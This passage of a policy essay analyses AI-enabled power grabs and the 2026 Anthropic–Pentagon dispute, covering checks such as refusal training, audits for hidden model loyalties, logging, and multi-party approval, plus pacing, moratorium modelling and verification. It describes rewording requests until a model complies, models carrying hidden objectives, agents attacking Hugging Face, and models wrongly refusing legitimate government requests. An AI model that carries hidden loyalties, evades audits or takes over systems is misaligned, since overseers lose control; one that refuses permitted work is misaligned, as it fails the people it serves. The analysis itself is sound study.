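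- Developers could align AI with a broad group of people, though whoever controls the training could later narrow the group.
- Research on *robustness* tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when users attempt to trick it. This makes misuse harder without giving the holder finer control, but it also preserves any bad goals the model already has.
- *AI control* aims to limit the damage a model can do even if it is misaligned, so safety depends less on making it obedient.
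- Governments could require outside risk assessments, make companies liable for harm and reduce the pressure to race.

They think social measures often reduce both risks at once, and so deserve more weight than narrow technical ones. They don't recommend abandoning alignment, since its protection against loss of control may outweigh some extra misuse. Their argument rests on a few current techniques, and they call the matter "necessarily speculative". But their argument gives a reason to doubt that a leader becomes safer simply by solving alignment first.

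### Five proposed checks

The most direct check is to train AI to refuse unlawful orders. If AI reliably refused them, the president could not use automated units against the legislature, and the chief executive might be unable to have AI create hidden loyalties. Davidson and colleagues also suggest a simple rule that autonomous weapons may never fire on a country's own citizens at home.

Refusals can fail for several reasons. The law may be unclear, particularly in a constitutional crisis in which a president and a court give opposite orders. The AI may know only what its user tells it, so a false report of a foreign invasion could make an unlawful order look lawful. Telling the AI to defer to a court would settle the disputed cases but give the judges enormous power. Some steps towards a coup are legal, and building a hidden loyalty into an AI may be one of them unless legislators forbid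 it.

A plotter can also keep rewording a request until the model complies. If the model refuses 95 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is about 64 per cent. A soldier asked that many times would probably report the plotter. The people who train the model may even have a version that doesn't refuse, since companies use such versions for research.

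For this reason, Davidson and colleagues want several people to approve sensitive uses, such as retraining a model or giving orders to a large group of weapons. A different officer could instead command each group of weapons, so that nobody directly controls enough of them to stage a coup.

Requiring approval does little to prevent misuse if the approvers nearly always approve whatever they are asked to. As in the earlier example, five people who each refuse an unlawful request 5 per cent of the time will all approve it 77 per cent of the time. If each refuses half the time, that falls to 3 per cent. A leader who can appoint and dismiss the approvers can raise the figure again, so some of them should answer to someone else, such as the legislature.

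A model with a hidden loyalty would appear to pass both of these checks, so auditors also need to examine its behaviour, its internal workings, and the data and code used to train it. In a 2025 experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. Teams that could study the training data succeeded, but a team that could only ask the model questions failed.

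This is evidence that audits can work if the company grants full access. But the hidden objective was far simpler than a loyalty that a superhuman AI researcher might design. Auditors with much weaker AI could miss such a loyalty, and if they borrowed the company's own AI, it might have the same loyalty. Someone could also change the model after the audit, though a digital fingerprint of the weights would make this detectable as long as the leader can't alter the record.

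Outsiders who can read the logs would be better able to catch a plotter who keeps rewording a request. They could also see that an executive was using a huge amount of computing power for an unexplained project. Davidson and colleagues want companies to share this information with auditors and with legislators from all the major parties, and to publish what they safely can. They also want AI to alert outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup.

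Logs are hard to use because they contain so much material. Anthropic's staff already read only a tiny share of the transcripts that its monitoring systems flag. Much of a plotter's work would look innocent, since lobbying is legal and defenders look for the same software flaws as attackers. Reviewing logs the next day is too late when one order to an armed robot may be enough to cause a disaster. Companies also have reasons to keep logs private, including lawsuits and trade secrets, and Axios warns that the money and power at stake will tempt their leaders to hide worrying signs.

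The final proposal addresses exclusive access directly, by sharing the best AI among the branches of government. If the legislature, the courts and the opposition had models as good as the president's, they could check his legal arguments, look for intrusions in their networks and plan a response.

Branches of government with equal models may still be unequal in power. If the president's office can run a million copies and the legislature a thousand, the legislature has the same quality of advice but far less labour. If one party controls every branch, sharing the models changes little. And if every branch uses the same company's model, a hidden loyalty in that model would affect them all, so Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy from several independent developers. Each extra user also gives spies another target. Davidson and colleagues would therefore share political and strategic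 advice widely, but restrict weapons research to a few government bodies that watch one another.

A determined leader could try to remove all five checks. Davidson and colleagues answer that some, such as a contract that gives a company and a government a veto over each other, would be hard to remove without resistance. They also think that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up, and that even imperfect checks would make such opportunities rarer. This is plausible, but only if the checks are in place before the AI is powerful enough to help with a coup.

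### Whether existing institutions are enough

Sceptics can point out that very few of the more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 were in mature democracies. Soldiers there are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too, so a plotter has little reason to think others will stand aside. Elected leaders who weaken the checks on their power can still lose elections, as Poland's governing party did in 2023.

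Competition between companies adds some protection. The leading companies have overtaken one another within months, so a chief executive with a hidden plan would probably not keep the best AI for long. A competitor's model could help audit hers, and an army could refuse to depend on one supplier. Davidson and colleagues themselves note that the number of groups training models near the frontier has risen. A government could also use competition law to break up a company that became too strong.

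Sceptics have a good case that an AI-enabled coup is not imminent. No army has replaced most of its soldiers with AI, so there is no robot army for a company to secretly command. Even with exclusive access to the best models of 2026, a plotter would still need the help of many people.

The record of mature democracies is less reassuring about later AI, because it comes from a time when plotters needed human soldiers. A loyal army can't protect the constitution if AI has replaced the soldiers, and competition cases take years. Rival companies give little protection against a head of government who has legal authority over all of them. They would protect the public better against a rogue company executive, but that protection would weaken if one company got 20 months' worth of progress ahead of the others.

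Supporters of going first can't easily rely on the sceptics here. If AI remains too weak to replace soldiers and officials, existing institutions may well be enough to prevent a seizure of power, but a four-month lead will then bring only a modest military advantage. If AI becomes strong enough to give the leader a decisive advantage over a foreign state, the leader's own legislature would be an easier opponent, because it would have no missiles and much weaker AI.

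## Deciding who may set limits on government use

Most of the checks that Davidson and colleagues propose need somebody outside the leader's circle who can set and enforce limits. In 2026 Anthropic tried to limit how the American government could use its AI, and the government shut the company out of military work. The dispute is the best evidence so far on whether anyone can check the leader, which is the second half of the sixth premise.

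### The refusal and the designation

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest public account of what followed is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), where Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits.

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI selects and attacks people without a human decision. In autumn 2025, during talks about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two prohibitions.

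On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He warned that if Anthropic still refused by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without limits. These threats seem inconsistent, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to the armed forces and the second that it is essential to them.

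Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March his chief negotiator, Emil Michael, told Amodei by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

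### The government's case

The government mainly argues that the president and Congress, whom voters elect, should set limits on its use of AI, rather than Anthropic's unelected managers. A missile manufacturer doesn't choose the army's targets. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. If every supplier added its own limits, a commander would have to know which company's model each system used and what that company had forbidden.

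The government also argues that a supplier's limits could fail troops in action. Suppose an air-defence system uses Claude to tell enemy drones from friendly aircraft, and the model refuses because it misclassifies the task as autonomous killing. Soldiers could die before anyone replaced the software. In a milder case in 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though the agency was using the commercial version and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception, but there would be no time for a call with a missile on its way.

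In his written case for the designation, Michael went further and warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. But no one disputed in court that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model that it has delivered. To change anything, it would have to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its contractors would test first.

The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly build its own views into a future model. A 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues gives this argument some support, because a team that could only question a model failed to find its hidden objective. However, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The danger applies to every supplier, so it doesn't explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic.

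### Anthropic's case

Anthropic says today's AI is not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It accepts that the military makes military decisions, and says it never objected to a particular operation. Amodei described the two exceptions as "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

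Anthropic argues that surveillance law has not caught up with AI. An American agency can buy records of people's movements from data brokers without a warrant. This mattered less when analysts had time to study only a few people. An AI could combine such records into profiles of almost everyone, and each step might be lawful because legislators never imagined anyone doing it on that scale. A promise to use AI only for lawful purposes gives little protection against this, particularly as the government's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful.

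The argument about reliability is likely to weaken as models improve. The Pentagon can also test a complete weapon in ways that Anthropic can't, so Anthropic is not obviously the better judge of when a weapon is ready. The argument about surveillance gets stronger as AI improves, because a more reliable model would be better at watching people.

The two sides disagree about what Anthropic prohibits. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael as saying on television on 20 November that the company's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. But RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company had permitted weapons development. Michael may have meant the ordinary commercial terms, which are stricter than those for the Pentagon.

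### Two laws and two results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
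| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Judge Lin struck down the designation on 27 August | The judges upheld the designation, 2 to 1, on 25 September |

Judge Lin held that Section 3252 is aimed at hidden sabotage, and that a company which openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. Hegseth had also skipped a required step by not explaining why milder measures, such as ending the contract, would not be enough. The government conceded that he had no legal power to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

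In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic *manipulates* Claude by training it to refuse some tasks. He called this a "certainty" rather than a risk, though he did not doubt the company's "noble intentions". Section 4713 applies to any person, and he read it as requiring no bad motive. The majority therefore thought the two results were compatible.

The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that, under this reading, a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay could also count as a supply-chain risk, and so could one that sends out updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts and should cover only acts of the same kind. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on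 a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

The courts reached different results partly because the two laws are worded differently, and partly because they disagreed about why the government acted. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. She noted that Anthropic had worked under the same two limits for two years while the Pentagon praised it and gave it security clearances. The majority in Washington found that the government acted because of the contract dispute, since the Pentagon had kept negotiating after Anthropic published its views on AI safety. The two courts were considering largely the same events, though Judge Lin was also reviewing Trump's and Hegseth's much broader orders of 27 February.

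They also differed in how much they trusted the government on national security. The Washington court had refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference with military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

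Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, either by the same three judges or by the full court. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, it argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

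The request was still pending in late November, so Anthropic entered December 2026 with one designation struck down and the other in force. Defence contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon itself was not using Claude for "war activities".

### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. In July 2026 it published principles describing the limits in its contracts. The principles, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions". The Pentagon kept OpenAI even though the company has one more written limit than Anthropic.

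The wording of the contract may explain this. When OpenAI announced the agreement, it published a passage from the contract that lets the Pentagon use its AI for all lawful purposes. The passage bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. If the Pentagon changes its policy, the limit changes too. Anthropic wanted limits that would change only with its consent. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safety measures in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was criticizing a competitor, and outsiders can't judge whether he was right without the full contract. OpenAI may also have negotiated firmer terms after February.

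Even less is known about the other suppliers. Hegseth said they had never raised Anthropic's concerns, which suggests that they accepted the "any lawful use" clause, and his January order required that clause. But neither the remark nor the order shows what their current contracts contain. More is known about Anthropic's failed contract negotiation with the Pentagon, much of which is public because the government filed the emails in court.

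One company's refusal achieves less when other companies can supply a model. A ruler who needs a hundred officials may have to give up if one of them refuses, but a government that needs an AI model needs only one willing company. If four companies could supply the model and each had an even chance of refusing, the chance that all four refused would be about 6 per cent. If the leader in the running example had refused, its government could have bought an equally good model from the nearest rival four months later, provided that the rival was American and willing to sell.

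Refusing is also expensive. Anthropic told Judge Lin that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The company could evidently afford this, since it raised $81.3 billion on the stock market in November, a record according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might have given in.

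### When the government limited the company

In June 2026 the US government limited a company instead, when its sudden export restrictions led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide. The government had aimed its order at foreign nationals, but a company can't easily check every user's nationality, so such an order may also cut off people it was not meant to affect.

The government may have good reasons for such an order. Its intelligence services might know that a foreign state is about to copy a model or use it in an attack, and the company might not know this. An order that takes effect at once also leaves a spy less time to react.

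The government could avoid Anthropic's limits by giving up its product, but Anthropic was legally required to obey the government's order. The two episodes are more worrying together than alone, because a government that can insist on unrestricted use for itself and cut off everyone else could end up with something close to the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. The government had not gone that far in 2026. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic but did not do so, and the June order did not cover other companies' models.

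### Comparing the sources of limits

| Who sets the limit | What they can see | How fast they can act | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Its own tests of the model, but little of its secret use | Before it signs a contract or delivers a new model | Owners, customers and regulators |
| Courts | The evidence that the two sides present | Weeks for a temporary order, months for a ruling | Higher courts |
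| Legislature | What officials disclose, including some secrets | Usually months or years | Voters |
| Military leadership | Nearly everything, if officers report it | Hours or days | The president |

A supplier knows its model's weaknesses better than anyone but often can't see whether the customer is keeping to the contract. Judge Lin's order records that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits on the Pentagon. If an officer had used Claude to profile a million Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a journalist, if at all. A model trained to refuse is harder to get round than a contract, but the court in Washington counted such training as manipulation. If that ruling stands, the Pentagon has a legal ground for excluding any supplier that builds in a safeguard.

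Courts can force a government to explain itself, as Judge Lin did. She issued a temporary order 17 days after Anthropic sued, but her final ruling took more than five months and the ruling in Washington took 200 days, both longer than the four-month lead in the running example. In 200 days, a leader working at five times the old pace would make about 33 months' worth of progress. Courts also have to wait for someone to sue. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance programme because the challengers couldn't show that the government was likely to be watching them. Anthropic knew that the Pentagon had excluded it, but citizens under secret surveillance would not know they had a case.

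Legislators have the best claim to set lasting limits, since voters can remove them and their laws bind both companies and generals. But they are slow. Both laws Hegseth used predate ChatGPT, and Congress wrote them to address threats such as malicious code and foreign spies. Oversight also depends on what officials choose to disclose. Section 3252 required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered, but the six identical notices he sent them left this out. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Such reports could show legislators what goes wrong, but a reporting requirement does not forbid any use.

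The armed forces know their own weapons and can change their rules quickly. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't ban such weapons, and senior officials can approve exceptions. Such a rule can restrain a reckless officer, but it can do little to restrain the defense secretary, who can rewrite it. For example, Secretary Hegseth changed the terms of the Pentagon's future AI contracts with one memorandum.

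Congress should decide how far the government may use AI to watch its own citizens, because the government has a stake in the answer and companies have no mandate to decide. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses, and Anthropic has called for regulation of all leading American developers. Reliability is more of a technical question. Suppliers could tell the Pentagon where their models fail, and its testers could apply standards set by law to decide whether a weapon is ready.

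Until Congress acts, a supplier's refusal is a weak but useful stopgap. As long as several companies sell comparable models, Anthropic can't veto anything, because the Pentagon can buy from someone else. That answers much of the government's complaint about unelected managers, but it no longer would if one company used its AI for research first and got 20 months' worth of progress ahead of the others. Its managers could then deny the government something it couldn't get elsewhere. If they instead agreed to every government request, no other company would have a comparable model to withhold.

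## Comparing the alternatives to going first

The seventh premise is that no alternative would serve the world, or at least the leader, better than going first. The four main alternatives are for the leader to give defenders first access to its strongest models, slow down with other developers, agree on a verified limit with its rivals, or build the technology with them in one shared project.

### Giving defenders the strongest models first

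Suppose the leader finishes a model that is very good at finding software flaws. It could give the people who maintain important software early access, wait while they fix the flaws, and release the model more widely once it has better safeguards.

Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source projects access to the model. By late May, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and identified 23,019 problems. Experts checked 1,752 that the model had rated serious. More than 90 per cent of these were real flaws, but only 62 per cent were serious.

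Repairs came much more slowly. In May, the Indian Express article *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reported that Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and that they had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send fewer reports until they caught up.

By 2 November the public record listed 37,966 findings of all severities, according to figures from the security company VulnCheck cited in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic had reported 4,866 of them to maintainers, and less than 5 per cent of those, 217, were marked as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the record had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes since September. The maintainers of curl,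 a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

However, the record leaves out much of the work. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that it covers only flaws Anthropic itself reports to open-source projects, so repairs Microsoft made to its own products with the model's help would not appear. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than the record shows for all projects combined. Mozilla has paid engineers, while many open-source projects rely on a few volunteers, so the shortage is probably of people who can check and repair code. A better model would help these projects only if they could trust the repairs it wrote.

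OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests. When OpenAI announced the model in September 2026, it said it planned to expand access and loosen the restrictions through Daybreak.

Someone has to choose which defenders get access first. Anthropic gave exclusive access to about 50 companies and projects that it considered critical, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Mythos hittar 3900 sårbarheter i öppen källkod*. The eleven that Help Net Security names are all headquartered in the United States. Their products are used worldwide, so foreign customers benefit too, but a foreign power company that writes its own control software may have to wait. A developer making the choice could also favour its best customers, and a government could leave out countries it wanted to spy on.

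A defence-first strategy needs no promise from any rival. In the running example, the leader has four months before its nearest rival can find the same flaws. The leader gives up some income by delaying general release. If the leader is a government, it gives up more, because it can't use a flaw to enter an enemy's network once everyone has repaired it. A growing backlog of unrepaired flaws is an early sign of failure, since a thief who stole the list could attack thousands of systems. The open-source backlog was still growing in November.

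Only a developer at or near the front can give defenders this head start, so the case for defence first is partly a case for being ahead. But defence first also protects people in rival states and doesn't require a military build-up. It does nothing to stop a rival from building superintelligence.

### Slowing down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down, two years after hoping for an "eternal 1991". His reasons were that AI had been speeding up AI research considerably since about the summer and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet.

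His plan has three steps, which companies and governments don't have to take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Some agreements would need government help for legal reasons, presumably because competition law restricts what rival companies may agree among themselves.
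3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cheating. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

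In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law in November that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a general rule on pacing. The speed limit might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, about a third of a four-month lead.

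If the rival in the running example didn't also wait, the leader could lose three months of its four-month lead in one 90-day wait, or the whole lead in two 60-day waits. The actual loss would be smaller, because the leader's staff could keep working while it waited.

Amodei wants American companies to slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects. But he hopes to gain a year or two, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. He would need a longer lead or Chinese cooperation, and he is seeking both. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger measures against model theft and distillation. Anthropic has argued separately that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid wasting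 it. But tighter controls may make the Chinese government less willing to slow down.

### Whether democracies need to stay ahead

Amodei argues that a Chinese lead would be dangerous because Chinese projects would take risks with alignment that American companies are working to prevent. Even if those projects avoided a disaster, he adds, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

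Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds this argument "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capability China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A drone force needs minerals, factories and trained units as well as AI. He also notes that Amodei fears AI may escape human control, yet assumes that in Chinese hands it would obey the state. A large American lead might also provoke China into acting against Taiwan. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, written before the September essay, similarly criticizes Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma.

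Bauschard is largely right about the drones, though a large lead in hacking would be more dangerous, as he accepts. The argument about careless rivals doesn't depend on military power, because an escaped AI could harm everyone. But the incident that alarmed Amodei happened at an American company, and he says similar, less severe ones have happened across the industry. That makes it hard to be confident that a Chinese leader would be much more careless than an American one.

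Other critics think Amodei's plan does too little. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic encourages others to race to superintelligence by racing itself, and that its safety standards are still badly inadequate. Amodei hopes competitors will copy Anthropic's good practices, but Zvi points out that a company could set an example from second place. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence.

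President Trump rejects slowing down and said in Shenzhen in November that he opposed anything that would control or restrain the technology (Interfax-Ukraine, *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*). OpenAI's Sam Altman agrees that companies need to pace frontier AI development, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic. Legislation has mostly stalled. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that this may change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, though the White House may still resist.

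Companies that slow down give up revenue, and patients may wait longer for treatments that AI could help discover. The agreement would begin to fail when one company shortened its tests because a competitor had released something better. Evaluators embedded in the company could notice this before the public did, but they could report it only if the company let them.

### Why two rivals might both accept a moratorium

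A moratorium would go further and stop the development of superintelligence until some condition was met. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the campaign group Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, asks for a ban until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and until the public strongly supports building it.

Critics answer that each state would gain by continuing while the other stopped. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a mathematical model to argue that this isn't always true. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute.

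In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence. There is no such risk if a pausing state wins, but pausing makes winning less likely. A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control, both states lose *C*, which can be much larger than 1 because extinction may be far worse than defeat.

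If the states are equally capable and both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory, which is worth 0.5. If one of them races instead, its chance of winning rises to about 82 per cent in the version with little uncertainty. It has a 69.5 per cent chance of a safe victory and a 12.3 per cent chance of causing a disaster, so racing is worth 0.695 − 0.123*C*. Pausing is better when *C* is above about 1.6.

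This assumes that the rival pauses. If the rival races, pausing is the better choice only when *C* is above about 8.9. When *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state wants to pause only if it trusts the other to pause too. The table applies the formulas of Roussel and colleagues to two equally capable states.

| Version | Both race if *C* is | Pausing requires trust if *C* is | Both pause if *C* is |
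|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the benefit, little uncertainty | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

Uncertainty helps because racing no longer improves a state's chances as much. Sharing the benefits helps because defeat is less frightening.

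A lead affects the two sides differently. In the winner-takes-all version with little uncertainty, suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both sides made the same choice. The leader then prefers to pause, whatever the rival does, once *C* is above about 1.4. The rival has little chance of winning unless it takes risks, so it races against a pausing leader until *C* reaches about 3.6. Between these values, the leader pauses and the rival tries to overtake it. If the loser could keep 30 per cent of the benefit, the rival would stop racing at about 2.2, so a leader that wants a moratorium has a selfish reason to offer its rival a share.

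In the model, a state that pauses can still build superintelligence and win, which it couldn't do under a permanent ban. Its caution also removes all the risk, whereas in reality even a careful project could lose control. The 15 per cent risk from racing is a judgement based on surveys of researchers. If that risk were only 5 per cent, *C* would have to be above about 2.9, not 1.6, for two equal states to prefer a mutual pause. Each state in the model also chooses only once and can't cheat in secret.

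Nobody knows what value governments would give *C*. Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried, and cite opinion polls and two events from 2023: 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, and President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Governments can also worry about losing control but worry more about losing to a rival.

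### What inspectors could check

Inspectors could start with chips, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. A treaty could require manufacturers to record who buys each chip, and owners to report where it is. Tracking new chips would be easier than tracking the millions already sold, some of which have been smuggled.

A site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs roughly 150 megawatts of electricity, which makes it hard to hide. But power use shows only how much computing a site does, and a data centre that serves customers can use about as much electricity as one that trains a forbidden model.

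To find out what the chips are doing, inspectors would need access to the site or its records. Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check the snapshots against the developer's account of its training runs. If 2 per cent of the chips at a site had kept evidence of forbidden work, a random sample of 200 would include at least one of them about 98 per cent of the time. The method doesn't cover chips that inspectors don't know about. The developer would also want proof that the inspectors weren't stealing its methods.

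Better algorithms would make a limit on chips harder to enforce each year. If efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,700 in three years. That many chips use less than 6 megawatts, so a state could hide them in an ordinary industrial building. The limit would have to become stricter over time, and inspectors would have to visit many more sites.

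Countries have broken arms control agreements in secret. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then greatly expanded its secret programme. Iraq accepted nuclear inspections but hid much of its weapons work from the inspectors until its defeat in 1991. Spies and scientists can sometimes notice what inspectors miss. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British physicists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

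The terms of a moratorium would also determine what happened to the leader's advantage. If both sides stopped on the same day, the leader in the running example would keep its better model, which the rival might find unacceptable. If both could continue up to the leader's present level, the rival would catch up in four months. Either way, the leader would give up its chance to turn the lead into a larger advantage. Early signs of cheating would include unexplained chip purchases, delayed inspections and leading researchers who suddenly stopped publishing.

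### What Washington and Beijing have settled

The two governments are still a long way from such an agreement. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

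Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the announcement didn't define "incident". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Beforehand, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought an arms-control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

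The main result was a principle for military AI. Bessent says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that both leaders agreed neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying Xi wanted the two countries to ensure AI "remains under human control".

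This principle is broader than the one Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, since an officer who approves a list of 500 targets in a minute is involved but may have no real influence on the outcome. Neither government can easily check how the other makes such decisions.

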